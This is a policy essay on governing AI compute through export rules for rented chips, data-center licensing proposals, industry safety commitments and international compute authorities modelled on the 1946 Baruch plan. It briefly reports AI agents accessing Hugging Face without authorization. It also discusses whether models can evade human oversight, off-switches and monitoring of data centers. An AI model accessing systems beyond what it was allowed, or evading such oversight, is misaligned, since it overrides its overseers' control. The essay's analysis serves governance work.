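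Export officials normally have the most influence before a sale. BIS has tried to keep that influence for as long as the chips work by regulating changes in how they are used. A safety regulator would also need to keep its influence for that long.

Data centers that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Applying by then isn't enough, so an operator that applied on time could still have to cut off those companies or risk future export restrictions if BIS took too long to decide.

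The rule doesn't define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold. The firm also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator has to apply without knowing which restriction it would otherwise break.

### How BIS will decide

BIS will review applications case by case. It hasn't promised to approve or refuse any group of applicants, so an operator can't easily tell customers whether their service will continue. No standard exception to licence requirements applies unless BIS makes it available.

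Politics could also affect licensing decisions. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, has to administer the rule, but it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. President Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers and that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), he suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Operators might reasonably expect licences to be easier to get when relations with China are good.

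A data center may supply any amount of computing power without a licence for "commercial recommender systems" if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products and content. The systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and the exclusion doesn't cover anything that generates new content.

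A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s to choose which videos to show its users, but would lose the exclusion if it also ran a chatbot on them. BIS couldn't detect the chatbot from the customer's name or ownership, so someone would have to examine what the chips were doing, with methods like the sensors and recomputation described earlier. Any safety licence with an exception for harmless uses will have the same problem.

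### A licence threshold is not a cap

The rule sets no maximum for licensed data centers, which could supply restricted companies with 12 million TPP or 12 billion. The threshold caps only what operators can supply without a licence, and those that don't want to deal with BIS will probably keep their restricted customers just below it.

The rule also depends on the customer's nationality, so an American, French or Indian company is free to rent a million H100s abroad for a training run, provided it isn't working for a restricted company.

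The rule had been in force for only about two weeks by early December 2026. Most of the 90-day transition was still to come, and BIS was accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule shows that a government can write a capacity threshold for rented chips into law, but it is too early to tell whether operators can measure that capacity or whether BIS can enforce the threshold.

### Whether BIS needed Congress first

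BIS may not have had the authority to issue all of the rule. In January 2009, it advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. Cloud companies relied on this advice for years.

BIS now describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. There is a reasonable argument for that, since the licence formally applies to chips, which BIS undoubtedly regulates, and export law already treats some changes within a foreign country as transfers. BIS had also used its power over chips to limit remote access before. A January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register required Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen customers and prevent unauthorized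 remote access.

The argument is weaker when the chips are already installed and only the renter changes. The operator ships nothing, so BIS is in effect licensing a service. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the regulations, allows this.

BIS itself also seems to have had doubts. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it thought the law had to change first. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill, told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports didn't apply to remote access. The House passed the bill, but it hadn't become law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18.

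Section 744.23, an older control dating from October 2023, requires a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. BIS now says this has always covered cases in which such a company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

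The older test is stricter for small data centers, and the new one is stricter for large ones. At a site with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese customer with 600 would exceed the older test's limit of half the chips but stay below the new threshold. At a site with 100,000, the customer could have nearly 50,000 under the older test, but the new rule would require a licence at 758, less than 1 percent of the site.

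The claim that the older test existed all along is hard to believe. When BIS issued the 2023 rule, it asked the public how to address cloud computing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). BIS would have had less reason to ask if it thought the rule already covered the main cases. Legal 500 concludes that before November 2026, export controls didn't bar data centers from giving restricted companies remote access. A company that followed BIS's published advice could now have to report itself for doing so.

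Congress could settle the question for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

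Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let US-based cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would give companies legal clarity about reporting, but voluntary reporting is a much weaker measure than a licence requirement.

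## What oversight the industry has proposed, accepted and resisted

BIS now licenses the supply of chips to some data centers abroad, but doesn't require American ones to hold a licence. Microsoft, which owns American data centers, suggested stricter oversight in May 2023. Its president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed in *Governing AI* that a new regulator license both the most capable AI models and the data centers that run them.

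### Microsoft's two licences

Smith wanted to license only a small number of models at the frontier. He suggested defining these "highly capable" models at first by their training computation. He expected that measure to become outdated, so he wanted the regulator to move quickly to a definition based on what a model can do. A data center would need its own license if a developer tested or ran such a model there.

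| | Model licence | Data center licence |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The model's developer | The data center's operator |
| To qualify | Advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, tests by internal and outside experts | Cybersecurity, physical security, a safety architecture and possibly compliance with export controls |
| Afterwards | Monitoring after release; permitted uses only, in a licensed data center | Protect the models and share information about threats; identify customers in sensitive cases; help enforce export controls; be able to stop AI that runs critical infrastructure |

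The supercomputer that OpenAI used to develop GPT-4 shows how the licences would fit together. Microsoft built it exclusively for OpenAI near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 GPUs. Under the blueprint, OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator in advance about a large training run, assess the dangers, arrange tests and use a licensed data center. Microsoft would have held the licence for the Iowa site, and might have had to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. The regulator could then have compared the two companies' reports, which BIS might not have been able to do under its September 2024 proposal.

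Smith extends the banks' know-your-customer duty into what he calls KY3C: know your cloud, your customers and your content. The developer would have to know the cloud, which means using a licensed data center. In sensitive cases, whichever company deals directly with a customer would have to know who that customer is. This could be the developer, the app maker or the data center operator, and Smith leaves open who would keep the records when several are involved. The content duty, which has little to do with data centers, is to label AI-generated video and audio so that the public can recognize it.

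Microsoft's proposed licence depends on which models a site runs, so a site with a million chips wouldn't need one if it ran only ordinary models. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, coverage depends on the number of chips, and a site with 17 H100s is covered whatever they are doing. It is much harder for an inspector to check which models a site runs than to count its chips. Smith's list of duties for licensed operators also contains no limit on training and no visits by inspectors.

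The duty to stop AI that runs critical infrastructure covers systems such as power grids and traffic control. The data center operator would need a separate way to intervene if the application's own safeguards failed. Smith considered the objection that a very capable AI might get around this control, and answered that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude unable to evade human oversight.

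That answer is out of date. In July 2026 a large number of AI agents accessed the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorization, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The incident doesn't show that AI agents could defeat a power switch, but a regulator would now have to test the switch against current models.

In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, published a month after the blueprint, Smith asked the G7 countries to include model licences and duties for data center operators in a voluntary code, which each country would then write into its national system. He also wanted countries to accept each other's safety certifications for AI systems, much as they do for aircraft. If governments also accepted each other's data center licences, an operator could avoid repeating the same checks in every country,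 but a licence from the weakest regulator would be accepted everywhere too.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's chief executive had called for licences nine days before Microsoft published its blueprint. Sam Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Registration alone would be a much weaker measure, because the government couldn't refuse a developer. Altman was firmer in person, saying he would create an agency that licensed the most capable AI efforts and could take a licence away, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The agency could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

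Altman's written proposal covered models but not data centers. Smith endorsed a licensing agency and wanted it to cover data centers too, because he thought a regulator would need that to enforce the model licenses. This would have been awkward for Microsoft, which would have been reporting to the regulator on a company it was funding. Altman told the Senate that Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January.

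OpenAI turned to data centers a year later, for a different reason. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes six measures to stop thieves from stealing a model's parameters:

- chips that can prove their identity, so that a model can be decrypted only on authorized ones
- networks that can be cut off from the internet, and strict separation between a cloud provider's customers
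- stronger physical security, possibly including remote "kill switches" that isolate a data center or wipe its data after a break-in
- audits against security standards written for AI
- AI tools to help defenders
- backup controls and continued research, on the assumption that some measures will fail

A safety regulator could use several of these measures. For example, if a model could run only on authorized chips, a regulator that controlled the authorization could confine the model to licensed facilities. OpenAI had a different purpose, and wanted audits so that developers could trust cloud providers with their intellectual property. It also warned that the necessary chip security was new and would probably have flaws.

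One of the measures OpenAI wanted would keep cloud engineers and data center technicians from reading a customer's model, which would make a licence harder to enforce. A provider that can't read the model can't check that it is on an approved list, so inspectors would need the developer's cooperation as well as the operator's.

OpenAI has promised similar controls for its projects in partner countries. In its statement on security for those projects, OpenAI says that nobody will get access to the most sensitive material without its direct approval, and that some advanced models may be too risky for some sites. This resembles a private licensing system, in which a developer decides which data centers are safe enough for its models. A regulator could build on OpenAI's reviews of data centers, but OpenAI can change its conditions whenever it likes.

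By May 2025 Altman was more worried about too much regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that he told the Senate the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a marked change from his 2023 testimony. President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order four months earlier, so a licensing agency also had much less political support.

### Company positions in 2026

The companies have since put much of their effort into rules they write for themselves. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, commits the company to testing its most advanced models for five dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and the ability to escape human control. Microsoft tests during and after training, and at least every six months after that. If it finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it promises to pause development and deployment. Microsoft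 makes that decision itself, whereas an agency would have made it under the licence Microsoft proposed in 2023. Microsoft's own experts also decide when to bring in outside evaluators.

Microsoft's thresholds are far above those in the draft treaty. Microsoft also tests a model after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. If it doesn't know how much computation another company used to train a model, it assumes 10²⁵ FLOP, so fine-tuning triggers a test above about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 33 times the amount of further training at which Scher and colleagues would impose a ban.

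Microsoft makes one promise about hardware that a safety regulator would recognize. For models in its most dangerous category, it expects to physically limit the bandwidth between the machines that hold a model's parameters and the outside world. Its aim is to prevent theft, whereas Scher and Thiergart proposed slow links to prevent training, but inspectors could verify both in much the same way.

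OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its safety practices fit with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September the company called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This proposal is closer to OpenAI's 2023 position than to Altman's 2025 testimony, although mandatory rules don't have to include a licence.

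Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a developer could learn things that no power sensor would detect, such as what a training run is for. But they would be there at the company's invitation, and they couldn't check how many chips its cloud providers had supplied unless the arrangement extended to those providers.

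In November ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, joined several governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Microsoft among the supporters and quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, who supports the declaration's content but expects it to fail without regulators to follow up.

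The promise to shut systems down comes closest to what a licensing authority would want. A developer that runs its model on rented chips can stop the model, but it needs the data center operator's help to keep those chips from doing other work. Of the companies these reports name, only Microsoft is a major owner of the rented sites.

### The White House Accord

The broadest American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The one-page text sets out four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

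| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from getting into other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026 |
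| Board committee | Review the audits and enforce repairs | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Under these dates, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to check. The White House described the standards as internal, so two companies could pass their audits while doing quite different things.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. But a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. A licensing authority could avoid this by assigning the auditor or by requiring auditors to report to it as well as to the company's board.

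The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it doesn't appear to apply to the wider AI industry. The Accord leaves room for later federal legislation, according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

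The Accord is a poor substitute for a data center licence because it does not cover the owners of several of the largest sites. SpaceX and Meta own two of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking, but Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which own the other three, did not sign. The Accord does cover many of the models at those three sites, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity there, but it does not cover the companies that control the power supply and physical access.

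The audit that companies have already accepted could still be useful to a future regulator. An auditor who checks how a company monitors its models during training will need to know which training runs took place. If the companies also had the auditor record the chip-hours and total computation of each run, inspectors would have the kind of record they need. The companies haven't promised this, but it would add little work to the audit.

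### Turning chips off from a distance

Nvidia has been much less willing to accept controls inside its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no such features and shouldn't have them. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness because hackers and hostile governments could also find and use it. He didn't object to monitoring software that customers use knowingly.

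The security argument is serious because chips' security features have often had flaws, and an attacker who could switch off every H100 in a country's hospitals and banks would do enormous damage. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want chips that the US government could disable.

Nvidia's objection to chip kill switches rules out the chip locks that Scher and colleagues describe, which several governments would control. It matters much less for a licence that applies to a building, because officials can cut the power there. OpenAI's kill switches also differ from the ones Nvidia rejects, because they would isolate a data center or wipe its data after a break-in, not disable a chip wherever it is.

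### What companies practise, promise, propose and refuse

| | Cloud operators | Model developers | Chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already practised | Quotas, billing records, basic identity details | Tests of their own models, some by outsiders; occasional voluntary pauses | Usage counters and confidential computing |
| Promised | Microsoft: bandwidth limits around its most dangerous models | External auditors, board committees, embedded evaluators, shutdown in an emergency | Nvidia signed the Accord, but its controls concern models |
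| Proposed | Microsoft, 2023: licensed data centers, reports of large training runs | OpenAI, 2023: a licensing agency; 2026: mandatory national rules | OpenAI, a customer, asked in 2024 for chips that prove their identity |
| Refused or resisted | Industry comments to BIS against identity checks for every foreign customer | Altman, 2025: rules that slow companies down; Google and Meta hadn't signed the Paris call | Nvidia: kill switches and backdoors |

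Most of the recent promises by developers are to let outsiders examine their models and management. Few companies have offered to let anyone count their chips or check what each chip is doing.

A few agreements concern the buildings themselves. Global News describes a voluntary agreement in Canada between leading AI companies and the government about new data centers. It covers pollution, noise, water and electricity because local residents complain about them. The electricity figures might help an inspector, but the companies didn't agree to them for that reason.

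The California and European legal requirements that OpenAI's framework addresses also apply to developers and their models. Companies have therefore spent money on testing teams and safety documents, which they could reuse under a model licence. A facility licence would require them to build much more from scratch, such as chip registers and sensors that inspectors trust.

### Whether licences protect established companies

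When Smith presented the blueprint in Washington, he said "AI will require a license". GeekWire pointed out the same day that licensing could protect established companies from competition. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, and few other companies could match that.

This objection rests largely on the cost of compliance, which would weigh more heavily on small sites. Suppose a licence costs its holder $5 million a year in staff, security and audits, whatever the size of the site. At a site with 1,000 H100s, that would be 16 percent of the chips' price of about $31 million, every year. At a site with a million H100s, it would be 0.016 percent. Some compliance costs would rise with the number of chips, but probably not a thousandfold.

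Microsoft also stood to gain customers. Under its plan, developers of highly capable models would have had to build a licensed data center or rent space in one, and Microsoft is one of the largest companies renting out such space. A regulator should therefore be careful about letting Microsoft write the technical standards, though its commercial interest doesn't prove that Smith was insincere.

Events in 2026 also offer some evidence about who gets to influence the rules. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. The government kept its rulebook private, and smaller AI labs objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Without access to the rulebook, small companies can't prepare to follow it. Baker Botts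 reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would create an anti-competitive "moat".

Smith defended the licence by saying it would apply to very few models. He added that smaller operators than the cloud giants could qualify, such as an electricity company with its own data center, and that developers would have several licensed providers to choose from. His first point is persuasive as long as the threshold is high. A company that spends $310 million on 10,000 H100s could afford a licence that costs $5 million a year. For a company with 16 H100s, the same licence would cost ten times as much every year as the hardware itself.

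Another reply is that the large companies haven't acted as if licensing were clearly good for them. If a licence offered easy protection from competitors, Altman would have had little reason to move away from the idea in 2025. But he may have concluded that Congress wouldn't pass it, or that it would slow OpenAI down more than it would hold back newcomers.

How licensing would affect leading companies and start-ups depends mostly on what the licence forbids. Microsoft's version would have let a licensed company keep training larger models, so anyone who couldn't get a licence would have fallen further behind. A licence with a training ceiling would restrict the leaders much more. The owner of a million chips would lose the right to train frontier models on them, while a start-up with 500 chips might never have planned to train one. But the ceiling would also stop the start-up from catching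 up, and the leaders could keep selling access to their existing models.

A training ceiling would therefore make licensing much less attractive to the largest companies, but it wouldn't remove the burden on small ones, which would also have to move their chips under the draft treaty. A regulator could reduce that burden by paying for monitoring equipment at small sites and charging large sites in proportion to their chips. It should also publish its rules, except for details that would help someone evade inspection, so that new companies can find out what a licence requires before they buy hardware.

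## Public or international facilities as the only large clusters

Any licensing system leaves the largest clusters with companies that have a commercial reason to test the limits of their licenses. A stricter design would ban private operators from holding large clusters. A government or an international body would run the big data centers, and companies would either rent time there or give the staff their code and data to run.

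The idea dates from 1946, when the United States proposed putting the world's dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority.

### The nuclear plan of 1946

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. They included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, the chairman of a large public power agency. The consultants first looked for a way to inspect nuclear plants that national governments would own. They unanimously concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone couldn't provide security.

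The main problem, in their view, was rivalry between countries. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share many steps, so a country that ran its own peaceful plants could switch them to making bombs. Countries that suspected one another would have a strong reason to cheat, and inspectors would constantly be questioning governments' good faith. Staffing would also be hard, because one uranium plant might need 300 inspectors to check on individual employees as well as instruments, and well-qualified people wouldn't want such dreary work. An agency that only inspected would also be slow to keep up with new technology.

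Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Countries and companies could still operate small research reactors and, later, some power plants, but they would need a licence from the authority and would lease "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be unsuitable for bombs.

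*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that letting only one authority run a certain kind of plant would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else's plant of that kind would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority could also design its own plants to be easy to audit.

The same argument applies to AI chips. If large private clusters were illegal, inspectors would only have to find them, whereas at a licensed private site they have to tell a forbidden training run from the operation of a legal chatbot.

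But the nuclear plan also relied on denaturing, which people at the time wrongly believed would work, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The closest AI equivalent to denatured fuel would be chips that can run a model but can't train one, and those aren't ready yet. Until they are, companies could use any chips they were allowed to keep for training, so the authority's monopoly would have to include quite small clusters.

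### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position to the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for swift punishment of violators and would have stopped the great powers from using their UN veto to escape it. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs only after the control system was working.

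Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the process would have started with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Americans could also have abandoned the process partway through without losing much. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would give up its advantage first. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, and the veto would remain.

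The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko objected that the report would in effect rewrite the UN Charter and said a ban on atomic weapons should come first, according to the Australian delegation's *Cablegram UN1072* (1946). Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had also been unhappy with American inflexibility, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

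A more flexible American delegate probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined" because the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, had conflicting global interests and by mid-1946 were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin and his foreign minister didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

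*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That reluctance was certainly part of the cause, but even governments willing to share control would have found it hard to settle who would disarm or open up first. The fight over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the veto probably had little strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

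The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, oversees nuclear sites but doesn't own the world's fuel. By then uranium had proved more plentiful than expected, so a monopoly on mines was no longer practical, as Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. Only a few companies make advanced chips, which would help an authority for AI, but it would have to collect millions of chips already in use.

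### Two designs for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility, in a neutral place such as Singapore, with the sole right to train advanced AI. Everywhere else, member states would make cloud providers block training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, and build more capable ones only after proving the earlier ones safe.

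MAGIC's monopoly covers large training runs but not large clusters. A company could keep a million chips to run a chatbot, so inspectors would still have to find out whether it was training on them. Hausenloy and colleagues expect little difficulty enforcing the monopoly domestically because cloud providers already track the size of training runs. That tracking wouldn't cover a company like Meta, which trains on its own chips. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a lasting ban would require governments to track chips.

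A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) is closer to the nuclear plan. It would gather most of the chips used for advanced AI, for both training and inference, in one or a few monitored locations. AI research using more than a certain amount of computing power could take place only there, and the threshold would fall as training methods improved.

| | MAGIC | IOCCR |
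|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Not specified | The organization controls them; legal ownership not specified |
| Who votes | No voting rule | Member states appoint the leaders, and a parliament can dismiss the executive; harsher sanctions on members need more votes |
| Who gets access | Vetted researchers; members share the benefits; possibly remote computing time for others | At first the organization, for limited purposes; later member states, under quotas and for approved uses |
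| Existing private sites | May stay open if they train nothing above the limit | The largest become the first approved sites, and the organization may merge them |
| How members could stop the facility | No procedure | A minority can order a pause or use remote off-switches; as a last resort, a state could attack |

*Taking control* (2023) also recommends MAGIC and promises "democratic oversight" of powerful AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whether the United States would have one vote or half the votes, or whether an outvoted member would have any option besides leaving.

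Under the IOCCR proposal, the off-switches would work if about 30 percent of members agreed, though the share could be higher. With 40 members, 12 could shut down the chips. This would prevent a few powerful states from protecting a dangerous project. But those 12 could also cut off everyone's AI services, and might threaten to do so to win an unrelated dispute. A threshold above half would make that threat less likely, but would let a bare majority shield a project that frightened everyone else.

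The last resort is a missile strike on the facilities, which would be far from cities for this reason. The proposal's author argues that a strike needn't provoke nuclear retaliation, because milder measures would come first. This relies heavily on the restraint of a government under attack. Only militarily powerful states could use this option, so small members would depend on the vote. The author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

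### Taking over private sites

The US government controlled the American nuclear plants in 1946, so it could have handed them over without buying out a company. Compensation mainly concerned the owners of uranium and thorium, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left it to later negotiations. Private companies own most of the large AI data centers, and neither AI proposal sets terms for compensating them.

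The cost would be very high. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents in total. At about $31,000 per H100, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use, the chips would cost roughly $150 billion. This estimate is rough because newer chips generally cost less per unit of computing power and used ones lose value, but it also leaves out the buildings, the power equipment, and the other 94 sites that Epoch AI covers. The owners would probably also demand payment for lost business, which could be worth more than the hardware.

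An authority could save money by leaving the chips in private ownership and hiring the companies to run the sites. The wartime atomic bomb project also relied on industrial contractors. The authority would keep experienced staff and decide what runs on the chips. But the contractor's employees would still control the machines, so inspectors would have to check that they ran only what the authority had approved, which would make the arrangement quite close to a strict licence.

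The location of the chips would be another obstacle. The 1946 plan would have spread dangerous plants among countries to keep a strategic balance, whereas the five largest AI sites are all in the United States. To divide their chips equally among the United States, China and a third location, an authority would have to send about 3.2 million H100-equivalents abroad or build matching capacity there. Either way, the United States would lose its lead over rivals, as it would have in 1946, and Congress would first want to know what other countries were giving up.

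### Who would get computing time

Existing public supercomputers provide some precedent for allocating computing time, though on a much smaller scale. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing program, invites researchers to apply and has experts review the proposals. Its JUPITER machine in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100, giving it less than 2 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. No existing public program excludes private clusters, so rejected applicants can rent chips elsewhere, but under a public monopoly a rejection could end the project.

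Applications for computing time suit research projects of limited duration, but a popular chatbot needs thousands of chips around the clock. The authority would therefore have to give popular services long-term allocations and keep separate capacity for research.

It would also need a way to choose between applicants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that countries could bid for the safer power plants, since those with little coal or water power would offer the most. An auction of computing time would be quick and give officials few chances to do favors, but the largest companies would outbid universities and start-ups. The IOCCR would use quotas that take account of population and need. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a quota based on population alone would leave it with far less computing power than it has now.

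How much the authority learns would depend on how companies use the site. If companies rented machines and encrypted their data, the authority would see little more than a cloud provider does today. If they submitted their code and data, its staff could check each job before running it, but the authority would then hold the secrets of every competing AI company in one place.

### Public operation compared with private licences

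Public ownership removes the profit motive for breaking the rules, but the operator may still be too eager to build powerful models. MAGIC's purpose is to develop advanced AI safely, and its researchers might want to believe that their next model is safe enough. Miotti's draft treaty would create a similar conflict of interest. The agency that enforces the training ceiling would also research powerful AI, and the ceiling could be lifted if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. A separate body should decide whether to lift the ceiling.

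*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that combining development and control is an advantage because engineers who build reactors make better inspectors. That is a good reason for inspectors to have technical experience, and perhaps to rotate through the facility, but it doesn't justify letting them approve their own projects.

A licensing system could start sooner, since the operators and buildings already exist. The IOCCR proposal is modeled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of several countries under a common authority after the Second World War. France announced the plan in May 1950, and the institutions were working by the summer of 1952. That was quick for a treaty organization, but if the largest AI sites kept doubling in capacity every seven months, they would grow about 14-fold in the same 27 months. Governments would probably have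 to freeze construction while they negotiated.

With fewer sites, the authority could afford better guards and stricter vetting. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut sensitive systems off from outside networks, monitor scientists' private lives and make them sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences. They cite the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. This is a poor example because Soviet spies obtained information about the bomb from Los Alamos, as Summerscales describes. A facility that holds the world's most advanced models would be an even more attractive target.

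Isolation also works only for research, because a site that answers the public's questions has to connect to the internet. The IOCCR would therefore need to keep its public services well separated from its most dangerous models. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety research than one closed institution. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be a reasonable compromise, although it would be harder to guard.

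Any host country could seize a data center on its territory, whether a company or an international body ran it. The 1946 plan relied on balance, because a country that seized one nuclear plant would know that its rivals had similar plants at home. It also relied on the time a country would need to make a bomb after seizing a plant, which *The Baruch Plan* estimated could be 12 months, or less if the country had prepared in secret.

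Neither protection works as well for AI. A country that seized a site with a million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two and a half days at half the chips' rated speed. Other countries could seize the sites on their own territory to keep up, but several governments would then be racing to train the models the agreement was meant to prevent. If all the chips were at one site, as in the basic version of MAGIC, the host could seize them all, leaving other countries nothing to match it with. Off-switches the host couldn't disable would help, though hackers could attack them.

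### Who would control the authority

The strongest objection to a public monopoly is the power it would give to whoever controls it. A government that ran every large cluster in its country could decide which companies, researchers and critics had access to advanced AI. An international body would have that power over many countries. If its models became much more capable than anyone else's, its leaders might be able to resist any attempt to remove them.

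The 1946 plan proposed to reduce this danger by leaving as much work as possible in national and private hands and recruiting the authority's staff from many countries. A UN body would supervise the authority, much as Congress supervises American agencies through budgets and investigations. But budget control works only while an agency needs the money, and an AI authority that sold computing time to the world's largest companies might be able to pay for itself.

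The IOCCR would have more safeguards. It could use its most advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defenses against attacks. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, and national officials would watch its work continuously. These officials would need their own experts and direct access to the machines. Without them, they would depend on the IOCCR's staff to tell them what the models were doing, and wouldn't know when to use the off-switch.

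The IOCCR's executive would also be most powerful at first, when nobody had yet tested these safeguards. States would regain control over more of the chips "as the situation stabilizes", but the proposal sets no date for this, and an organization can usually find reasons why the situation isn't stable yet. A fixed expiry date for the executive's powers would be safer, because the IOCCR's leaders would then have to persuade members to renew them.

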